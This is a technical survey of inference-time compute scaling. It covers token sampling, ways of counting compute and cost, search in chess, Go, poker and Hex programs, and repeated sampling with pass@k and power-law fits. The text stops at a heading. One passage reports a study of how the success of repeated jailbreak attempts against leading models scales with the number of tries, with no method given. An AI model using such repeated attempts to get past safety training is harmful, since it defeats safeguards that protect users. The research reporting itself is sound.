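# Scaling inference-time compute: search, sampling and extended reasoning

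## What inference compute is and how it is counted

Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. Training compute is the computation used beforehand to set the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A training run happens once, whereas every question requires more inference compute. The amount varies because the same model can answer immediately, write pages of working first, or attempt a problem a hundred times and submit one of the attempts. On many tasks, the extra computation raises the share of correct answers. How large the gain is relative to the extra computation depends on the method and, to a surprising degree, on the unit used to measure that computation.

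### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. The web text dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contains 16.2 billion words, which convert to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Given the text so far, the model computes a score s_i for every token i in its vocabulary. The standard formula for the probability of token i is exp(s_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(s_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the software draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

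This drawing, or sampling, is why the same question gets different answers. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives one way of starting a solution a probability of 80% and another 20%. About one run in five takes the less likely start. Every later probability in that run then depends on a different text, so its answer may well differ from that of a run with the more likely start. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 94% and 6%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes the random draw but not quite all the variation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that differences in numerical precision and in how a server groups requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and this changes the text that follows.

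A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. In 2022 researchers got models to produce it by asking for it in the prompt; since late 2024 developers have trained models to produce it without being asked. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares the results of one small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with about 4 billion parameters, when only its thinking mode is changed. Accuracy was 53.0% with thinking off and 77.1% with it on, while the average output rose from 1,943 tokens to 8,728. Nearly 2,000 tokens is a lot for a bare answer, so the model was probably still doing some reasoning with thinking off.

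### Operations per token

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the products. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it generates. Training on a token takes the same forward pass plus a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. Kaplan and colleagues put the backward pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so training takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run on D tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) still treats 6ND as the common approximation. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N is the number of parameters active on a given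 token.

Inference compute includes processing the prompt as well as generating the answer. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) counts the compute for one sampled answer as 2N times the sum of its input and output tokens, so total compute grows in proportion to the number of samples.

The 2N rule also explains part of what a chain of thought does. A dense model performs the same 2N operations per token whether the question is trivial or very hard, so it has to process more tokens to do more computation on a hard question. The tokens it has already written also serve as a scratchpad for the ones that follow.

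The Qwen measurements serve as an example. With N at 4 billion, each token takes 8 billion operations. If we assume that the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, training took 6ND, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. The table leaves out the prompt and the compute used for attention, which is discussed below.

| Way of answering | Tokens written | Operations | Tokens written one after another | Questions answered before use equals training |
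|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 1,943 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1,943 | 15 billion |
| One long chain of thought | 8,728 | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 8,728 | 3.4 billion |
| 100 short answers in parallel | 194,300 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | about 1,943 | 154 million |

The hundred samples require 22 times as much arithmetic as the long chain, but they can finish sooner because they can run in parallel. In the last column, dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so a dense model of any size has used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

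### Three ways of spending more

A model's possible replies to a question form a tree. Each branching point is a partial answer, each branch is a possible next token, and each leaf is a completed answer. Hariri and colleagues sort inference-time methods by where in the tree they use extra compute.

Sequential scaling puts inference compute into a single reasoning path. The model reasons for longer, checks its work, revises, or continues because the software has blocked the end token. This is very simple to implement, but a run that starts from a misconception recovers only if the model detects the mistake, because there is no other attempt to fall back on.

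One form of parallel scaling samples several complete answers and reduces them to one, so the result doesn't depend on a single attempt. The reduction may use a vote for the most common answer, a program that tests each candidate, or a learned model that scores them. The bottleneck then becomes choosing the right answer. More samples make it more likely that at least one is correct (a probability called pass@k), but a correct answer doesn't help the user if the rule picks a different one. Choosing also takes compute. A scoring model must read every candidate, and a rule that compares every pair of 100 candidates makes 4,950 comparisons. Two methods that both draw 100 samples may therefore differ substantially in compute.

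The remaining approach is to search over partial answers. A program scores unfinished attempts, extends the promising ones and drops the rest, so little compute goes into completing attempts that are likely to fail. This works better than sampling without scores if the scores are good, but with bad scores the search may drop every branch that leads to a correct answer, and more compute later can't recover them. Many practical systems combine approaches, for example by searching first and then voting among the completed answers.

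### Why the units disagree

Researchers report inference compute in tokens, dollars, operations or elapsed time, and these measures can rank the same methods differently. *Thinking Before You Speak* (2025) compares its own method with a vote among five samples on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Both reached 61%. The new method took about half the time and wrote 1,000 tokens per problem, compared with 2,217 for the vote, but it read 18,164 prompt tokens, compared with 13,335. Which method is cheaper depends on the price of prompt tokens relative to generated tokens.

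Token counts mean different things for different models, because each developer decides how to split text into tokens. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the tokenizer of its Opus 4.7 model turns the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Willison noted that the increase was about 30% for the later Sonnet 5, while the list price per token stayed the same, so the same text cost more.

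The dollar cost of inference depends on the provider's prices and on how much the model thinks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, notes that OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and in the runs with reasoning analysed in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), those tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated text. Prices can also depend on prompt length. According to *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Google's Gemini Pro has separate rates above 200,000 input tokens: $4 per million tokens for input, $0.40 for cached input and $18 for output. List prices are a poor guide to total cost. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine tasks and found that in 21.8% of pairings the model with the lower list price cost more overall, up to 28 times more. A later version of their study puts the share at about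 one in three.

The price per question also varies within a single model. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) tested several commercial models on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at an average of $0.023 per call, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at an average of $0.216. Fable's median call cost $0.10 and its most expensive cost $1.99. Outsiders do not know N for closed models, so they cannot calculate the number of operations and have to use tokens and dollars instead.

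Even where N is known, the 2N rule leaves out attention, the operation by which a model uses earlier tokens to produce the next one. The compute this takes per token grows with the length of the text. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of attention to the 2N term is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. At a width of 4,096, the two are equal at about 49,000 tokens. In newer designs, they become equal at longer context lengths. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) places this point at 124,000 tokens for Qwen3.6-27B, in which only 16 of 64 layers perform full attention, and at 30,000 for a hypothetical variant in which all 64 do. The total attention compute for a text grows with the square of its length, so one chain of 194,300 tokens needs about 100 times as much as 100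 separate samples that add up to the same number of tokens.

Those figures count only arithmetic. For every new token, a chip must also fetch the stored record of earlier tokens, the key-value cache, from memory, and this can take longer than the arithmetic. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes this memory access in the count. For n samples of L tokens each and a short prompt, the total is roughly 2N·nL + (r + I)·D·nL². Here D is the cache size per token (not the training tokens of 6ND), r depends on how the model shares its cache, and I is the number of operations the chip could have performed in the time it takes to move one unit of data. By this count, attention outweighs the 2N term by a factor of 10 to 1,000 once outputs pass 4,096 tokens, far earlier than arithmetic alone would suggest. Small models have large caches for their size. Qwen3-0.6B occupies 1.2 gigabytes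 but needs another 3.5 to hold 32,000 tokens. Small models that reason at length therefore look efficient when only arithmetic is counted, but with memory included, a 14-billion-parameter model is more efficient than those with 4 and 8 billion, even at low accuracy.

Agents send their growing transcript back to the server at every step, so their cost also depends on how much earlier work the server can reuse. Wisznia and colleagues took recorded runs of one model and, holding its output fixed, calculated the cost of keeping the earlier reasoning in the prompt and of dropping it. Dropping it cost 1.74 times as much as keeping it when the server could reuse its work on the model's own tokens, but 0.34 times as much when the server could reuse nothing.

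Elapsed time is not a reliable measure of cost because of batching, the practice of running many requests through a chip together. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the simplest case. To produce one token for each of b requests, a chip must read all N parameters from memory once and perform 2N·b operations, and the step takes as long as the slower of the two. Nvidia's H100 reads roughly 3 × 10¹² bytes and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. For the 4-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, reading takes 2.7 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one request takes 0.008 milliseconds, so up to about 333 requests can share a step without slowing it.

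On an otherwise idle chip, the short answer takes about 5 seconds, the long chain 23, and the hundred samples about 5. The hundred samples therefore use less chip time than the long chain and finish sooner. On a chip already full of other users' requests, the hundred samples take up 1.6 seconds of its capacity and the long chain 0.07. These figures leave out the time spent reading the cache, which the chip must read separately for each sample, so the real advantage of sampling on the idle chip is smaller.

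Sequential delay is hard to reduce by adding hardware, because the chips sharing a model must exchange results at every layer. In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) found that using four GPUs cut the delay of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model by a factor of 1.7 on average, and slowed a 1.5-billion-parameter model. So efficiency rankings depend on the unit. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the correlation between ranking models by tokens and ranking them by elapsed time (1 would mean an identical order) is 0.90 on a set of logic puzzles but 0.27 on grade-school arithmetic.

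### Reading a logarithmic compute axis

Charts of inference scaling usually plot score on the vertical axis against compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. OpenAI's 2024 chart for its o1 model is an example. A straight line on such a chart means that score = a + b·log₁₀(compute). If b is 10 points and a score of 40% costs $1 per question, then 50% costs $10, 60% costs $100 and 70% costs $1,000. The line looks like steady progress, but each equal gain multiplies the cost by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) calls exponentially rising cost the signature of brute force, but grants that refined methods sometimes have it too.

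Such a line can't stay straight indefinitely, because a score can't exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range of compute, the curve is S-shaped, and the straight part tends to lie between scores of about 20% and 80%. Its slope depends on the test as well as the method. If nearly all the problems are easy for the model, or nearly all are too hard for it, the curve is flat however much compute is used.

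Two methods can be compared only where their curves cover the same range of compute, because a higher point further to the right may come from an older system given more compute. Where the curves overlap, the horizontal gap shows how many times less compute one method needs for the same accuracy. That gap depends on the unit on the axis. In the worked example, the point for a hundred samples is a factor of 100 to the right of the point for one sample if the axis shows operations, but almost directly above it if the axis shows time on an idle chip.

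Moving the curve to the left reduces the compute needed by a constant factor, but that saving is soon used up when compute requirements grow exponentially. A higher plateau or a steeper slope is worth more. Forethought's example of a steeper slope comes from game-playing programs, where alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. This halves the exponent in the compute the search needs, which doubles the slope.

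## 1997 to 2021: search in game-playing programs

On 11 May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. It spent about three minutes on each move and examined close to 40 billion positions in that time (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). Researchers used programs like this one to measure how performance rises with inference compute, and later how inference compute trades off against training compute.

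### Deep Blue and the value of another ply

A chess program searches a tree whose branches are legal moves. It generates every move from the current position, every reply to each, and so on to some depth, measured in plies (one ply is one player's move). An evaluation function then scores each position at that depth, roughly by how many pawns ahead the computer is. Deep Blue's function also scored positional features, and the engineers could change the weight of each feature between games.

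The program passes these numbers back up the tree by a rule called minimax. A position takes the highest value among its successors when the computer is to move, and the lowest when the opponent is. If move B allows replies worth +1 and 0, and move A allows replies worth −1 and +3, then B is worth 0, A is worth −1, and the program plays B. Alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work. Once the program has calculated that B is worth 0 and found the reply worth −1 to A, it can skip A's other reply, which could only lower A's value further. Pruning saves the most when the program tries good moves first, and nothing when it tries the worst moves first.

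Deep Blue had 480 custom chips and sustained about 200 million positions per second. Its ordinary search reached about 12 plies, and it followed forcing lines to about 40. By the account of Hsu, who designed the chips, searching four plies deeper multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand, or about 5.6 per ply. But Hsu did not think speed was sufficient. The 1996 version was tied with Kasparov after four games, but Kasparov then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. For the rematch, the team prioritized chess knowledge over speed and skipped software work that could have made the machine two to four times faster. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) likewise credit the machine's success to its complex evaluation function as well as its hardware and search extensions.

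*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the early measurements of how much stronger a chess program becomes when it searches one ply deeper. Strength is usually given on the Elo scale, where a lead of d points means an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 75% for a lead of 200. In 1982 Ken Thompson made the chess machine Belle play against copies of itself that searched one ply deeper, and the extra ply added 246 points on average. A second experiment a year later gave 217. If each extra ply multiplied Belle's compute by the same factor of 5.6, then 217 points per ply is about 290 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which is a straight line when Elo is plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis.

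These matches had only 20 games each, too few to show whether the line was straight. Heinz therefore ran 17,150 games with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, at depths of 5 to 12 plies, and found diminishing returns with 95% confidence. As depth increased, the deeper searcher won less often and drew more often. In an extended run of the experiment, the gain from one more ply fell from 169 points at 6 plies to 84 at 12.

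### Monte Carlo tree search

This approach worked poorly for Go, because nobody could write a good evaluation function for it by hand. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, used neural networks instead. One gave a probability for each possible move and another estimated who would win. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), combined the two in a single network, which takes a position and returns move probabilities p and a value v.

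The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree unevenly, one simulation at a time. A simulation starts with selection: from the current position it follows the most promising moves through the existing tree until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't yet contain. Expansion adds that position, with a branch for every legal move. For evaluation, the network computes v for the new position and a prior probability for each new branch. Backup then carries v up the path to the root, adding one to each move's visit count and updating each move's average value. (Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played quick games to the end from the new position and mixed in the results.)

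Selection has to balance moves that look good against moves the search has hardly tried. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, use a rule that picks the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that went through move a, P(a) is its prior probability, N(a) is its visit count, ΣN is the total visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it, so the search eventually returns to rarely visited moves.

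For example, a position might have three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We set c to 1 and start every Q at 0, with values running from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Before the first visit all the scores are zero, so we break the tie by choosing A, the move with the highest prior.

| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Path | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
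| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B, then a reply | +0.1 |

On the second visit, A scores −0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.10 and B scores 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.30, so the search visits B. On the third, B scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.41/2 = 0.61 and is chosen again. The position after B is already in the tree, so the simulation continues to one of the opponent's replies. The evaluation there is lower, which reduces B's average to 0.25. When time runs out, the program plays the most visited move. After three visits that is B, although the network alone would have played A.

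In training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. In the final test, with five seconds per move, it reached a rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though ratings this far apart depend on chains of intermediate opponents.

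AlphaZero, the more general version of the program, also learned chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, with a minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also gained more strength than Stockfish from additional thinking time. However, the number of positions examined is a poor measure of compute here, because the work per position varies greatly between programs. Deep Blue's work on one position was equivalent to at most 40,000 ordinary instructions, whereas one pass through the network of ELF OpenGo, an open re-creation of AlphaZero for Go, takes about 2 billion operations.

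### Training the network to imitate the search

The network in AlphaGo Zero learned from the search it was guiding. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same idea and called it expert iteration. The "expert" is a slow tree search and the "apprentice" is a fast network. In each round, the apprentice plays games against itself to produce positions, the expert searches those positions for better moves, and the apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices. The retrained apprentice then guides the expert's search in the next round, which makes the expert stronger.

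The test used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, here 9 cells by 9. Adding a trained network to a plain search of 10,000 simulations halved its speed, but the search then won 97% of games against the plain version. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. These results correspond to gains of about 600 and 42 Elo points, so the plain search would need about 14 doublings to catch up, even if each later doubling helped as much as the first.

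The training target also affected playing strength. One network learned to predict the move the search chose, and another learned to predict the share of visits the search gave each move. They predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was 50 Elo stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly equal, so training penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them and puts more weight on positions where a mistake does more harm.

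Later apprentices, playing without search and using a single pass through the network per move, beat experts from earlier in training that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The final program, which did use search, won 59.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a hand-built champion program, even when MoHex ran ten times as many simulations. The researchers could not obtain a newer and considerably stronger version of MoHex for comparison.

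AlphaGo Zero applied the scheme with roughly 100,000 times as much training compute. For each position in its self-play games, DeepMind stored the search's move probabilities π and the eventual result z, which is +1 or −1. Training then minimised

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the network's value towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. Starting from random play, three days and 4.9 million games were enough to beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Researchers later adapted expert iteration to language models.

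### Search with hidden information

A chess or Go program can search from the current position without considering how the game got there, but a poker program can't, because the players' cards are hidden. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows why with a small game in which only player 1 sees a coin toss. She can sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 after heads and loses her $0.50 after tails, or play on, in which case player 2 guesses how it landed. She gains $1 if he guesses wrong and loses $1 if he guesses right. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time, because playing on then earns player 1 the same on average as selling. Swapping the two selling prices raises this to 75%, even though the part of the game where he guesses hasn't changed.

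The poker program Libratus started from a "blueprint", a coarse strategy for the whole game that had been computed in advance. During play, it solved a more detailed version of its current situation. In this calculation, the opponent could choose to take what she could have earned against the blueprint, which ensured that the new strategy was no easier to exploit than the old one.

Libratus's predecessor, Claudico, lost to four poker professionals in 2015 by 9.1 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands, over 80,000 hands. In January 2017, Libratus beat professionals over 120,000 hands. The two programs differed in more than their search, so these results don't isolate the effect of search.

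Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, needed far less preparation than Libratus, although its game had more players. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that computing its blueprint took 12,400 processor-core hours and cost about $144. Libratus's strategy had taken 15 million core hours according to Carnegie Mellon University, where both programs originated, or 3 million according to Brown's thesis slides. Even the lower figure is more than 200 times Pluribus's. Pluribus mostly used the blueprint in the first betting round and searched a limited distance ahead after that. Beyond that distance, as Scientific American's *Humans Fold* explains, it let each simulated player choose among four strategies: the blueprint and versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising.

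Noam Brown, who later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, concluded that the field had been scaling the wrong thing. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026), Brown says the annual computer poker competition had become a contest of ever larger models, and presents planning during play as the change that followed. *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Latent Space's notes to a 2025 interview with him, equates one unit of inference compute with 1,000 to 10,000 times more model size, but doesn't define the unit, so the figure is hard to apply. Brown had already made the comparison with language models in a 2023 interview with the AI company Imbue, observing that developers were scaling up training while the cost of inference stayed fixed.

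### An exchange rate measured in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) directly measured the trade-off between training compute and inference compute. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against one another, with perfect play fixed at zero Elo. For each board size, he took the best rating at each level of training compute.

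These best ratings follow the same curve on every board: flat at the level of random play, then rising steadily, then flat again at perfect play. On the rising part, with training compute C in operations and a board n cells wide, his fit is

Elo = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · n − 4,400.

Ten times the training compute adds about 500 points, and each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. For a 9×9 board, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. Jones noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the player with the highest number won, but he thought the similarity might be a coincidence.

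All these ratings are for a search of 64 nodes, or positions, per move. Jones then varied the search between 1 and 512 nodes on the 9×9 board and found that ten times more training compute reduced the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen. If a model needs 450 nodes to reach some rating, one with ten times the training compute needs about 30, and one with a hundred times needs about 2. The trade-off ends at one node because the search can't be reduced any further.

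The rate is a ratio, and the absolute amounts of computation are very unequal. Suppose the first model took 10¹⁵ operations to train and each node takes 500,000, Jones's figure for a small network that can learn perfect play on this board. Going from 450 nodes to 30 saves 2.1 × 10⁸ operations per move, but the extra training takes 9 × 10¹⁵, so total computation falls only after about 43 million moves. Jones attributes this difference to search having to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

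The rate comes from one game and very small networks. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found similar scaling with training in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. If their scaling law also applied to Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have played better with networks up to a hundred times larger for the same training time. They add that smaller networks have an advantage when each move has a time limit, since they need less compute to run.

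### What games provide

All of these programs had information that is missing from most language tasks. AlphaGo Zero's developers gave it the exact rules of Go, so it could compute the position after any sequence of moves. A language model can also compute the text that results from adding a token, but it has no rule for checking whether a new sentence follows from the previous one, or for computing the reply to an email it sends.

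Go offers at most 362 choices per turn, including a pass, and 9×9 Hex at most 81. A language model selects each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000, and one step of reasoning may take dozens of tokens, so the designer of a program that searches over text must first define what counts as a move.

A few lines of code can also determine the result of a finished game with certainty. This gives the network a reliable training target and lets the search correct a bad estimate by playing further ahead. Formal proofs and programs with good tests can be checked almost as reliably, but essays and business plans can't. A learned model has to score those, and a longer search has more chances to find an answer that the model scores too highly.

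## 2021 to 2022: many samples and majority votes

The first inference-time methods that worked well for language models sampled many complete answers to the same question and then chose one, without judging partial answers.

### pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, presented OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code. They tested it on HumanEval, their set of 164 handwritten problems that each require writing a short Python function. Each problem has an average of 7.7 automatic tests, and a sample is correct if it passes all of them. They scored Codex by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, which Kulal and colleagues had used in 2019. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

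Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random k of the n would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of k-sample sets that contain only wrong answers. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three samples and C(8, 3) = 56 ways to choose three wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

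Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives an estimate that is too low on average, as it is in the example, where the formula gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. This happens because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so underestimating p raises it by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

The best sampling temperature rises with k, because variety helps when only one sample has to be right. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

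Outside a benchmark, there may be no tests to identify the correct sample. Chen and colleagues tried choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. With a version of Codex further trained on standalone functions, this method solved 44.5% of problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample and 77.5% when using the tests to choose.

### A million programs per problem

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to use sampling on a very large scale. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) applied the system to programming contests, where entrants see a few example tests but judges score their programs on hidden ones. AlphaCode could submit up to ten programs per problem.

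AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each problem. To keep them varied, it wrote half in Python and half in C++, with random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt. Running the programs on the example tests eliminated about 99% of them, which could still leave tens of thousands. A separate model then produced extra test inputs. Their correct outputs were unknown, but programs that gave the same outputs on all of them were probably equivalent, so AlphaCode clustered those programs together. It submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. This order worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways.

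The best version of AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. In ten simulated contests, each with over 5,000 participants, an average of 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode. Without the limit of ten submissions, the figure fell to 48.8%, but AlphaCode then submitted 28.8 programs for each problem it solved, up from 2.4.

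### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested whether repeated sampling works on a wider range of tasks. They drew 10,000 independent answers per problem on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs and programming contests. They also made 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported to open-source software projects. Each attempt was a complete trajectory in which the model read and edited the code. Their main measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct.

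| Model | Test | Coverage with few samples | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.44% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43% of issues. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

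Some of these successes may be luck. The tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues can give different results on the same code, although removing those issues had little effect on the overall findings. On the mathematics sets, a sample counted as correct if its final answer was right, whatever the reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought behind correct Llama answers to GSM8K and found that more than 90% were sound. They did not check the reasoning of Pythia-160M, a very small model, and some of its 57% probably comes from lucky guesses.

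Most of the coverage curves roughly fit an exponentiated power law,

c ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b)),

where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are positive constants for a given model and test. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite points has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. It would put coverage at about 70% with 2,500 attempts and 76% with 10,000.

### Where the power law comes from

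Improvement is this slow even though the chance of failing any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, or roughly e^(−pk) when p is small. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the slow improvement to problems with success rates close to zero.

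After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and failed those with p well below it. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k, and it shrinks slowly if many problems lie near zero. Suppose that the density of problems at small p is C·p^(b−1). The average failure rate at large k is then

∫ (1 − p)^k · C·p^(b−1) dp ≈ C ∫ e^(−pk) · p^(b−1) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

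The last step substitutes u = pk and gives a power law in k, since the gamma function Γ(b) is a constant here. Because −log(1 − x) is close to x when x is small, the negative log of coverage follows the same law, the form Brown and colleagues fitted. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b requires this density near zero.

Chen and colleagues estimated Codex's success rates on two HumanEval problems at 0.17 and 0.005. The table below compares failure on those problems with average failure over an invented set of problems whose success rates p have density 0.5·p^(−0.5) (b = 0.5).

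| Attempts | Failure at p = 0.17 | Failure at p = 0.005 | Average failure in the invented set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 99.5% | 67% |
| 10 | 16% | 95% | 27% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 61% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.7% | 2.8% |

At p = 0.005, every 138 further attempts halve the chance of failure. In the invented set, each halving takes four times as many attempts as the one before. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the general factor as 2^(1/b), which is about 27 for the SWE-bench Lite curve.

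Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on Pythia's MATH results and on repeated attempts to jailbreak leading models, or get past their safety training. On individual problems and prompts, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and the success rates generally had the predicted concentration near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports the theory. Attacks on it succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

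The same concentration affects how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses pass@k to derive how many problems a model is expected to solve if it stays with each one until it succeeds. If b is 1 or less, the average wait for a first success is infinite, so such a model eventually gets stuck. Moving on after a failure avoids this.

Some problems may have p = 0, and if their share is π₀, coverage can never exceed 1 − π₀. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can shrink that share. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at high reasoning effort, to each of 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. On average, 45% of the answers were correct, but all 80 were wrong on 650 questions. Eighty attempts would have missed almost none of the questions if each had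 a 45% success rate, or even if the model had guessed at random among the typical ten or so options. On those 650, the model must have consistently favored wrong answers.

### Forecasting from a few samples

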